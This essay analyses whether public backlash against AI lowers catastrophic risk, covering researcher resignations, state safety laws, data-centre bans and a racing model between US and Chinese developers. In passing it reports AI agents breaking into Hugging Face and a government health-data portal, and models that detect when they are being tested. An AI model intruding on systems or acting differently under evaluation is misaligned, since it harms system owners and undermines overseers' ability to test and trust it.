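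Evidence on recruitment is thinner, and the most vivid examples come from companies that don't build frontier AI. Xataka's *En Silicon Valley hay trabajadores de las grandes tecnológicas* retells the story of Gary, a 23-year-old who joined the data-analysis company Palantir on a salary of $250,000. One woman called him the devil when she learned where he worked. He now tells dates only that he works in artificial intelligence, without naming the company. If AI were as disgraceful as Miller imagined, that answer wouldn't help him avoid disapproval. Gary also hid his employer instead of leaving it, which suggests that social disapproval can be quite unpleasant without making employees quit.

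Pay gives people a strong reason to put up with disapproval. Most of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic became multimillionaires when the company went public, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). In the longer run, though, wealth could make stigma more effective, because someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to quit a job that their family dislikes.

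Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so one year of booming investment doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is his assumption that companies will keep needing scarce human researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading developers, reports that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, each resignation will slow them less than the last. A company that struggled to hire might also automate its research sooner, which is what the signatories fear.

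### Who leaves first

Stigma can also change what kind of people build frontier AI. Miller wrote that researchers in behaviour genetics and other controversial subjects had learned to cope with decades of hostility, partly because their fields had come to consist of stubborn, disagreeable people who could stand it. If the same happened in AI, the researchers left would be those who cared least about other people's objections.

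A hypothetical company has 100 researchers, 40 of whom are cautious about catastrophic risk. Stigma drives out half of the cautious researchers but only a tenth of the others, because the cautious ones already had doubts about the work. That leaves 74 researchers, 20 of them cautious, so the cautious share falls from 40% to about 27%.

| Who leaves | Cautious researchers left | Others left | Cautious share |
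|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Half of the cautious, a tenth of the rest | 20 | 54 | 27% |
| A quarter of each | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| A tenth of the cautious, half of the rest | 36 | 30 | 55% |

Stigma raises the proportion of cautious employees only if the others leave at a higher rate. That could happen if the others joined mainly for status, which stigma takes away, while cautious employees feel a duty to stay. It could also happen if the public condemns work on more powerful systems but respects work on safety, although angry people don't always distinguish between the two.

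Hiring could reverse this loss, but only if unusually many of the recruits were cautious. To get back to 40 cautious researchers out of 100, the company would need 20 of its 26 replacements to be cautious. If only 40% of them were, the share would recover to just 30%. And stigma probably puts off cautious applicants first, for the same reason that it drives out cautious staff. One of Miller's readers thought this was already happening in 2023, and that fear of human extinction had kept many talented people from working on more capable AI.

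If stigma drove away a quarter of a company's researchers, the company would slow down. But it would also lose many of the people most likely to use the extra time for safety work.

In the worked example where the chance of catastrophe, R, started at 0.14, R would rise to 0.156 if the departures raised the cautious developers' own risk from 0.10 to 0.12. The people who left could offset this by winning a law that restrained the less cautious developers, but the law would have to cut those developers' risk from 0.30 to 0.22. That is a lot to expect from 20 people, though one well-placed witness can sometimes change a law.

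Some cautious researchers move to a developer they trust more. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Such moves make the new employer more cautious and the old one less so, which helps if the new employer is likely to be the first to build a dangerous system.

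Public resignations over AI risk are still rare. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, counts Coxon and nine other researchers who quit with warnings, whereas almost 1,200 employees signed the letter. Far less than half of the cautious staff has therefore visibly left. But those who stay may have less influence than their numbers suggest. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. They were presumably worried about their reputations among colleagues, which public hostility does little to protect.

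### Whether a sympathetic public helps people speak out

An employee thinking of speaking out has to weigh the personal risks against what it would achieve. A sympathetic public can make it easier to find another job or a willing journalist, and can give politicians a reason to act on the warning. Similarly, in the early twentieth century, Americans who resented big monopolies bought the newspapers that exposed them, and this reporting helped President Theodore Roosevelt break the monopolies up.

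Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best recent test. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. His post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" had more than 115 million views by the next day.

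Prospect points out that Coxon was a junior researcher and that philosophers and computer scientists had been giving similar warnings for years. The magazine suggests that his post may have finally turned an already uneasy public against AI. This is a sensible guess, and it means the backlash may have done more to spread Coxon's warning than to prompt it.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic also supported Coxon in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a change from earlier resignations. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't have a plan yet. If public sympathy makes it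 safer for people like Hubinger to say this and keep their jobs, it reduces the selection problem, because the company gets public criticism without losing a cautious researcher.

But neither man revealed a hidden danger. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared competition would make it cut corners later. Regulators can do more with a leaked test result than with a researcher's fears, but leaking a result is much riskier than voicing fears.

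Public sympathy also doesn't release employees from their contracts. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog post, summarises *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the post, companies may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to criticise their employer. Such a deal would have had little effect on Coxon at Anthropic, where he had no earned shares to lose, but a colleague with five years' worth would face a much harder choice.

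### Whether safety promises replace action

A company worried about its reputation can promise to be careful. Even an insincere promise may be useful, because journalists can quote it, investors can ask for proof, and a consumer regulator can treat a false claim as deception. Oil companies are the usual comparison. BP began advertising itself as "Beyond Petroleum" in the early 2000s, and ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks in 2018 after years of investor pressure.

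Critics call this greenwashing, meaning that the companies used slogans to win goodwill and kept drilling. Defenders answer that without the slogan BP would still have sold oil, and activists would have had no public promise to hold it to. That defence works only if the slogan didn't also calm people who would otherwise have demanded a law. Promises from AI companies could calm the public in the same way, which is a serious danger because a strict law could reduce the risk far more than any promise.

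A company's promise is useful largely when outsiders can tell if it has been broken. Mint reports that Anthropic says it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nobody outside the company can see when the two are in tension, so the promise is very hard to enforce. A promise to let an outside auditor test every new system before staff use it would be much easier to check.

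The former employees' accounts mostly support the critics. According to 不懂经, some of them said that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then didn't. Anthropic also consulted religious thinkers about its models' morals but wouldn't explain how their advice affected its decisions, and one of the thinkers wondered whether the company just wanted the credibility. People who quit in frustration are likely to remember broken promises better than kept ones, but they were also in a position to see whether leaders did what they had promised.

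Executives seem to see public hostility mainly as a publicity problem. Wilkins (2026) mocks them in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* for believing that feel-good messages can fix it. Publicity can make companies more careful, but it can also make them less frank. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears to sound reasonable in the press, according to the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

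### Public hostility or the companies' own accidents

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026 with 1,171 signatures. It asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argue that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the employees' open letter, and both companies endorsed it, so it was hardly a staff revolt. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the wording for attracting people who disagree about the danger, since it asks governments to prepare for a slowdown without calling for one now. The wording also made the letter easy for the companies to endorse, because it doesn't commit them to anything. Critics can still cite Amodei's signature if Anthropic later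 opposes tools for a slowdown.

The signatories' comments displayed most prominently on the letter's website are about the speed of progress, automated research and competition, and none mentions public hostility. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The organisers had probably started collecting signatures before the disclosure, so the incident is unlikely to have prompted the letter, though it may have persuaded more people to sign.

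The resignations fit the same pattern. Coxon told Mills that he left because of the pressure to win and because AI models are getting harder to monitor and can now detect when someone is testing them. He cited the summer's cyber incidents as evidence of the danger. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports published with OpenAI's products, quit over what he called a broken culture and also cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*. The people *New York* interviewed had known about the risks when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders.

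People may not admit, or even notice, that strangers' disapproval affected them, so these accounts probably understate the role of stigma. But researchers were already leaving OpenAI over safety before AI became an election issue, which suggests that insiders' fears don't depend on public anger. Ridicule does appear to have changed one of Coxon's decisions. In November he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but hesitated to give them up because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he pledged the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard reports.

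The companies, too, seem to have responded mainly to accidents. In a July interview that also covered the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development. OpenAI later cancelled the release of a new model after its own researchers raised safety concerns during testing, according to Dnews. But public hostility may have made these accidents more damaging to the companies, since a company that people already distrust would be hurt more by another accident.

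It may also have influenced some of the letter's less enthusiastic signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Public anger makes a panicked response more likely, so even sceptical employees have a reason to want a plan.

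## Whether rules born of backlash protect the largest developers

A rule that restrains AI companies can also entrench the largest of them by protecting them from competitors. Compliance may cost about the same whatever a company's size, which hurts small firms more. A ban on new data centres may make existing ones more valuable to their owners. Large companies may also lobby for rules that suit them. Voters who resent technology billionaires would presumably dislike all of this, but entrenchment raises catastrophic risk only if a few powerful developers are more dangerous than a larger number of weaker ones.

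### Compliance costs

Suppose a safety rule costs every company $10 million a year in legal fees, record-keeping and audits. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $100 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The small firm might have to cut its research or shut down, while the large one would be barely affected.

Some of the best evidence on how regulation affects competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They took the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and scanned 27,303 of them up to 14 times between May and December 2018. Each scan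 simulated a visit from France and recorded which vendors the site contacted.

A week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Sites mostly kept the big ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent:

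HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to zero when a market has many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when it has only one. It rose 17%, from 146 to 171, in the week after enforcement began. Without Google and Facebook it fell 6%, so those two companies account for the whole increase.

The increase was also short-lived. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall index had returned to about where they started, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. It is hard to tell whether the law's effect had disappeared, because vendor use had been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect, and Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites for comparison. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have stopped worrying about the law.

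Other research on the GDPR is mixed. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), cites work in which technology giants gained market share while smaller firms found it harder to compete. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in British mobile apps, where the same few companies remained about as prominent in tracking users.

The website study is weaker evidence about compliance costs than it first appears, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. They may have kept Google because its products were better or because a large vendor seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. Similarly, a bank might prefer a famous AI developer with a published audit to a startup without one, even if the law exempts the startup from audits.

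The effect would probably not be the same size in frontier AI, which is already far more concentrated. A market split equally among four developers would have an HHI of 2,500, the level above which American regulators at the time of the study called a market highly concentrated. The cost of training also keeps out far more competitors than a rule that costs $10 million to comply with. For a developer that spends $100 million on compute for one system, complying would add only 10% to that cost.

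### Exemptions for small firms

Recent state laws avoid much of the problem by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. The strictest is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The state can charge only these developers for the cost of running the law.

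The law firm Akerman estimates that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen companies. If compliance cost $10 million, a company just above the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue. That is 100 times the share a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay, but it is unlikely to drive anyone out of frontier AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same $500 million threshold. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)), so developers may well treat their rules as a national standard. The RAISE Act still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each new system and tell the state about serious incidents, but they don't have to register or publish a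 full safety plan (The Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

The first version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier system and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law bases its threshold on revenue instead, which is easier on startups but worse for safety. A startup that raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million training a system and sold almost nothing would have counted as a large developer under the first version. Under the amended law, it would have only the basic duties, even if its system were as dangerous as Google's.

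Compute is a better guide than revenue to whether a company needs an audit. Some companies that need one may have too little revenue to afford it, so a state could require audits of every frontier system and use fees from the largest developers to pay for small firms' audits.

Fines with a fixed maximum can also favour large companies. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is 0.6% of revenue for a $500 million company and 0.006% for a $50 billion one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum from $30 million to $3 million when it amended the act. GDPR fines, by contrast, can reach 4% of global revenue, or $2 billion for the larger company.

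Laws that respond more directly to voters' complaints may affect many more small firms. California's SB 1119, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). The law could drive small operators out of business if their audits cost as much as large operators' audits do. But few chatbot operators train frontier systems, so these closures would hardly change who builds the most dangerous AI.

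### Construction bans

Bans on new data centres are the clearest product of the backlash, and a revenue threshold can't protect startups from the bans' effect on the price of compute. According to DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market*, New York's moratorium does not apply to existing capacity. MindStudio, a software company, compares such bans to a city's limits on new housing, which help existing landlords by raising tenants' rents.

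Even a small loss of capacity could raise prices noticeably. If capacity fell by 4%, as in Rystad's more pessimistic forecast, and customers cut their use of compute by 0.5% for every 1% rise in price, prices would rise by about 8%. A startup that rents $100 million of compute a year would pay $8 million more, nearly as much as the safety rule would cost in the earlier example. A company that owns its data centres would avoid the increase and could charge its tenants more.

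The owners of existing data centres aren't always the leading AI developers, though. OpenAI relies partly on other companies' buildings, such as the one being built in Michigan for Oracle. A ban would therefore help Google, which both owns data centres and trains frontier systems, more than a developer that rents. Long leases at fixed prices would protect some tenants for a few years.

Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that a blocked data centre "simply goes elsewhere". If that is right, owners of existing data centres gain little, because customers can use the new one instead. But finding another site takes time, and so little rental capacity is vacant that prices could rise in the meantime.

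A government could also help startups directly. SB 53 includes CalCompute, a plan to give startups and academic researchers access to state-backed cloud computing, according to StateScoop's Fox-Sowell. But a public cloud also needs data centres, so it would compete for the same scarce space.

### Lobbying over the rules

In December 2025, after New York's legislature had passed an AI bill, Governor Kathy Hochul replaced its text with wording almost identical to SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). The final law also dropped a requirement for independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes this to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

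OpenAI and Anthropic have supported most of the recent state laws.

| Law | Main requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Did not endorse it | Supported it |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Supported it | Supported it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus annual audits | Supported it | Supported it |
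| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors register or seek a state credential | Supported both | Supported both |

The table's positions on SB 53 come from Fortune (2025). Government Technology goes further and lists OpenAI and Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents. The table also simplifies OpenAI's position on the RAISE Act. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that the company supported the law Hochul signed. But *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that OpenAI's president was a backer of Leading the Future, which had advertised against the bill and its sponsor, Alex Bores.

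In Illinois, the two companies disagreed with much of their industry over SB 315. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that nobody had yet settled how to audit frontier AI. TechNet, another trade group, also objected to the audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill still passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. Lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets.

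California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, were much easier for developers to support. Anthropic endorsed them in August and OpenAI followed hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. AB 1405 makes AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for a government credential. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. A developer that hires one voluntarily can cite the audit if someone sues it over harm from its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Large companies can buy that protection more easily than small ones.

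The three laws that put duties on developers exempt small firms from the heaviest of those duties, so these endorsements don't look like a plan to crush startups. The companies may think the laws are good, or may prefer a modest law now to a harsh one after an accident. OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the RAISE Act partly because it matched California's law, but said a single federal standard would be better, according to Global Relay.

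The laws could still help some large developers against others. Several already publish safety plans, so a duty to publish one adds little work for them and more for rivals that don't. In Illinois, auditors also check a developer against its own plan. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that auditors can't meaningfully check vague promises, such as that a company "may" seek outside advice. A developer can therefore make its audit easier by promising less, which is a more worrying kind of industry influence than a few favorable amendments.

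### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Safety advocates have some reason to want few frontier developers. A regulator with 20 specialists could assign five to each of four companies, but only one to each of 20. A small group can also agree on a pause more easily, because each company has fewer rivals to watch. The White House accord, for instance, needed only six companies to sign.

But having fewer developers doesn't guarantee less racing. Two evenly matched companies may race harder than ten companies with one far ahead. Gan's baseline has three competitors and still gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Even a single state-directed project might race against another country's.

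Antitrust critics, who want governments to break up or restrain dominant companies, have good reason to distrust agreements among those companies. Companies that agree to delay their products may also be agreeing to keep prices high, and competition law often forbids such deals. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. In its statement on the California bills, it called for "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases. A government could reduce the danger of a cartel by supervising the agreement and limiting it to safety.

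The critics' larger worry is that dominant companies will become too powerful to regulate. They use their profits to pay lobbyists, and a government that depends on their systems can't easily threaten to shut them down. Many safety advocates and the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed also worry about concentrated power. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, presented independent auditors as protection from "unchecked power in the hands of a few companies" (EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*). Auditors can expose broken promises but can't do much about a company's political influence.

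Depending on a few developers also creates single points of failure. If most banks and hospitals used one company's system, a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. More developers would help only if their systems didn't share the flaw, which is uncertain when companies use similar methods and data.

Open-model advocates want developers to publish their systems' weights, the numbers a system learns during training, so that anyone can run and study the systems. They argue that this spreads power and lets independent researchers find faults that a company might hide. The AI Alliance, a coalition that says it wants to "democratize" AI's benefits, lobbied against the RAISE Act. The case for openness is strong for systems that can't do much harm. But a developer can't recall published weights, so publishing them becomes much more dangerous once a system can help someone make a biological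 weapon.

In the worked example, the effect of entrenchment on R depends on which companies it protects. If it raises the cautious group's chance of being first from 80% to 90%, R falls from 0.14 to 0.12. If it instead cuts that chance to 70%, R rises to 0.16, even if no developer becomes more dangerous. But r includes the chance that a developer seizes power, which greater dominance could increase. In the 90% case, a rise in the cautious group's r from 0.10 to a little over 0.12 would return R to 0.14.

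The state safety laws have probably changed these numbers very little, because they apply to few companies and cost them little. A long national ban on data centres could have a larger effect. It would favour whichever companies already had the most compute, whether they were careful or reckless. A safety law can at least require the companies it protects to submit to inspection.

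## Slowing down in democracies while rivals continue

American voters can restrict only the AI companies that operate in their own country. If their anger slows those companies while Chinese ones carry on, developers who take fewer precautions could take the lead. The Economist's 2026 editorial in Mint warns that if America gave in to the backlash, it could lose the AI frontier to "authoritarian China", along with the cyber and military capabilities that come with it.

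The argument goes like this:

1. The backlash is stronger in democracies than in rival countries.
2. It slows developers in the democracies.
3. Their rivals don't slow down.
4. The democracies' lead therefore shrinks, or a rival overtakes them.
5. The new leader is less careful, so a catastrophe becomes more likely.

If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, America's lead must shrink. The rest of the argument depends on evidence, which is stronger for some claims than for others. Existing restrictions on data centres will probably delay American developers by between a few days and a month, while halving the growth of their hardware would delay them by about seven months.

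The Economist also warns that Europe and Canada could suffer unrecoverable losses if they stifled AI while others kept developing it. Those losses would be mainly economic. Few frontier developers are based in either place, so slowing down there would hardly change who builds a dangerous system first.

### Attitudes in China and the United States

In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI excited them, and 15% disagreed. Among Americans, 34% agreed and 55% disagreed. Of the Chinese respondents, 62% also expected AI to make their jobs better.

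The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Ipsos's Chinese samples lean towards educated people in cities, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The survey also took place before the American backlash of 2026, which may have widened the gap. Respondents in most other Asian countries, including some democracies, were also enthusiastic, though Japan was an exception. So the survey is better evidence of a difference between China and the United States than of one between autocracies and democracies in general.

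Chinese critics of AI also have less power to stop it, because they can't vote out a governor or force a local vote on a data centre.

### How far ahead American developers are

American officials are confident that the United States leads China in AI but vague about the size of the lead. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "obviously" ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Both have political reasons to say so. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees that America has an advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

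Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy from Nvidia under licence. Bessent said this was because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

America's lead over China in AI systems is probably much shorter than its lead in making chips, because Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries' data centres and copy methods that American researchers publish. The United States tried to stop these rentals on 16 November by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though it exempted companies based in America (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

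The argument depends heavily on how far ahead American developers are. If they are two years ahead, any delay the backlash has plausibly caused is far too short to erase that lead. If they are two months ahead, a one-month delay would matter a lot.

### Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

Chinese leaders at least talk about the risk of losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that their countries should work together to address AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

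The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists deception, self-replication and loss of control among catastrophic risks. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed.

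These recommendations show that people inside China's leading AI companies know about the dangers, but not that the companies follow the advice. The contributors were not speaking for their employers. They also left out military AI, where a government might be least willing to accept delays. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make companies undergo a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could sway opinion. But the rules don't cover systems that a company uses only internally, and one of those could be its most dangerous.

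The American record is not obviously better than China's. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal, according to VOA. Bessent was therefore wrong to tell CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". However, a count of known incidents would be unfair to American companies, because they disclose more about their accidents than Chinese companies do.

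The argument is stronger if it's about power rather than accidents. An authoritarian government could develop AI carefully and then use it to make its rule permanent. The Economist's concern about cyber and military capabilities fits this danger better. But a Chinese lead adds to the risk only to the extent that China is more likely than America to misuse it, and people who fear that American companies or officials could seize power will see a smaller difference between the two countries.

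### A model of racing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a smaller lead can raise the risk even if Chinese and American developers are equally careful and the Americans still finish first.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

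The teams may also dislike each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − ∆. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − ∆, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than ∆/e, and the leader can safely choose:

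s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1

When e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 chooses 40% safety. If a backlash reduces its lead to 0.1, it chooses 10% safety and still wins. Reducing e to 0.25 would bring its safety back to 40%, so in this model friendlier relations can make up for a smaller lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster by averaging over the capabilities that teams might turn out to have. It depends on what they know. As long as µ is no greater than e, the chance is:

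- 1 − µ/(en) if teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own
- 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(ne − e + 1)] if each team knows only its own
- 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if every team knows everyone's

The table applies these formulas with µ at 0.5, which means that a team can gain more by cutting precautions than by being skilled.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
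|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them both make disaster more likely. The probabilities are not forecasts, and they are high because µ, which measures how much skill matters, is set low. If skill mattered more, a reckless team would find it harder to overtake a capable one, and every probability would fall.

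Ignorance is safest in this model because a team that can't see a close rival has less reason to panic. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model of two firms supports this concern. According to Gan's summary, one of its results is that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Being able to check on a rival could therefore help end a race, even though learning that the rival is close could make the race more dangerous.

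### A safety law that covers only the leader

In the racing model, a ban on data centres lowers the leader's capability and so shrinks its lead, ∆, while a safety law fixes the leader's level of safety, s. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a law that applies only to the leader, but its effect is simple to calculate from their assumptions.

Suppose e is 1 and a law makes the leader choose 50% safety. If the leader is ahead by 0.4, it would have won with 40% safety without the law, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. Under the law, the rival can win by choosing just under 10% safety, which raises the chance of disaster to about 90%. If the leader is ahead by only 0.1, it would have chosen 10% safety without the law, leaving a 90% chance of disaster. Under the law, the rival can win with just under 40% safety, so the chance of disaster falls to about 60%.

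A one-sided safety law is therefore most harmful when the leader has a comfortable lead and would have used it for safety work anyway. In a very close race, the law can help even though the rival wins, because slowing the leader lets the rival take more care too. This works only if the rival sees how much the law has slowed the leader and takes no more risks than it needs to. The argument also depends on the assumption that the rival's victory is no more dangerous than the leader's, which The Economist would dispute.

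People don't always behave as the model assumes, but some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition makes them careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game is very different from a real company's decisions, but it suggests that if a backlash caused American developers to fall behind, they might become less careful themselves.

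### A six-month lead

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and needs four months for final safety work on a dangerous system. It can do the work and still be two months ahead.

Suppose a developer leads its rival by six months and needs four months for safety work. If a backlash delays the developer by four months and the rival keeps going, the lead shrinks to two months, and the developer must either skip half of the safety work or let the rival go first. A seven-month delay would put the rival a month ahead. The developer can finish the safety work and still go first only if the delay is two months or less. Existing data-centre restrictions will probably cause a shorter delay than that, but halving hardware growth would cause a much longer one.

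The result changes if the same events slow the rival. If L is the original lead, D is the leader's delay and f is the rival's delay as a share of D, then:

Lead left = L − D × (1 − f)

| Leader's delay | Rival unaffected | Rival loses half as much time | Rival loses as much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | Rival 1 month ahead | 2.5 months | 6 months |

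A rival that depends on the leader's methods may also lose time when the leader slows down. If a Chinese developer mostly copies American systems six months after they appear, delaying the American system by four months also delays the copy by about four months. That dependence wouldn't last forever. A follower can close the gap using published work, but after that it has to do its own research, and a long delay gives it time and a reason to start.

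Dependence on American chips has a different effect, which varies with export controls. Nvidia would keep making chips if towns refused data centres, and chips that American companies couldn't plug in might be sold abroad. Without export controls, blocking data centres in America could therefore speed up a foreign rival, which would make f negative. Strict controls could instead slow the rival. If they delayed it by two months during the American developer's four-month delay, the developer would still have a four-month lead, just enough for the safety work.

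Chip controls may become less effective as China develops its own chips. Trump has also suggested that Nvidia could be allowed to sell China its Blackwell chips after newer ones have overtaken them, which he expects to take two or three years, according to HeadTopics.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A lead reduces risk only if the developer uses it. If the American developer planned to spend two months of its six-month lead on safety work, a four-month delay would still leave time for all of that work. If it planned to spend none, losing the lead wouldn't reduce its safety work, though a change in which developer leads could still affect the risk.

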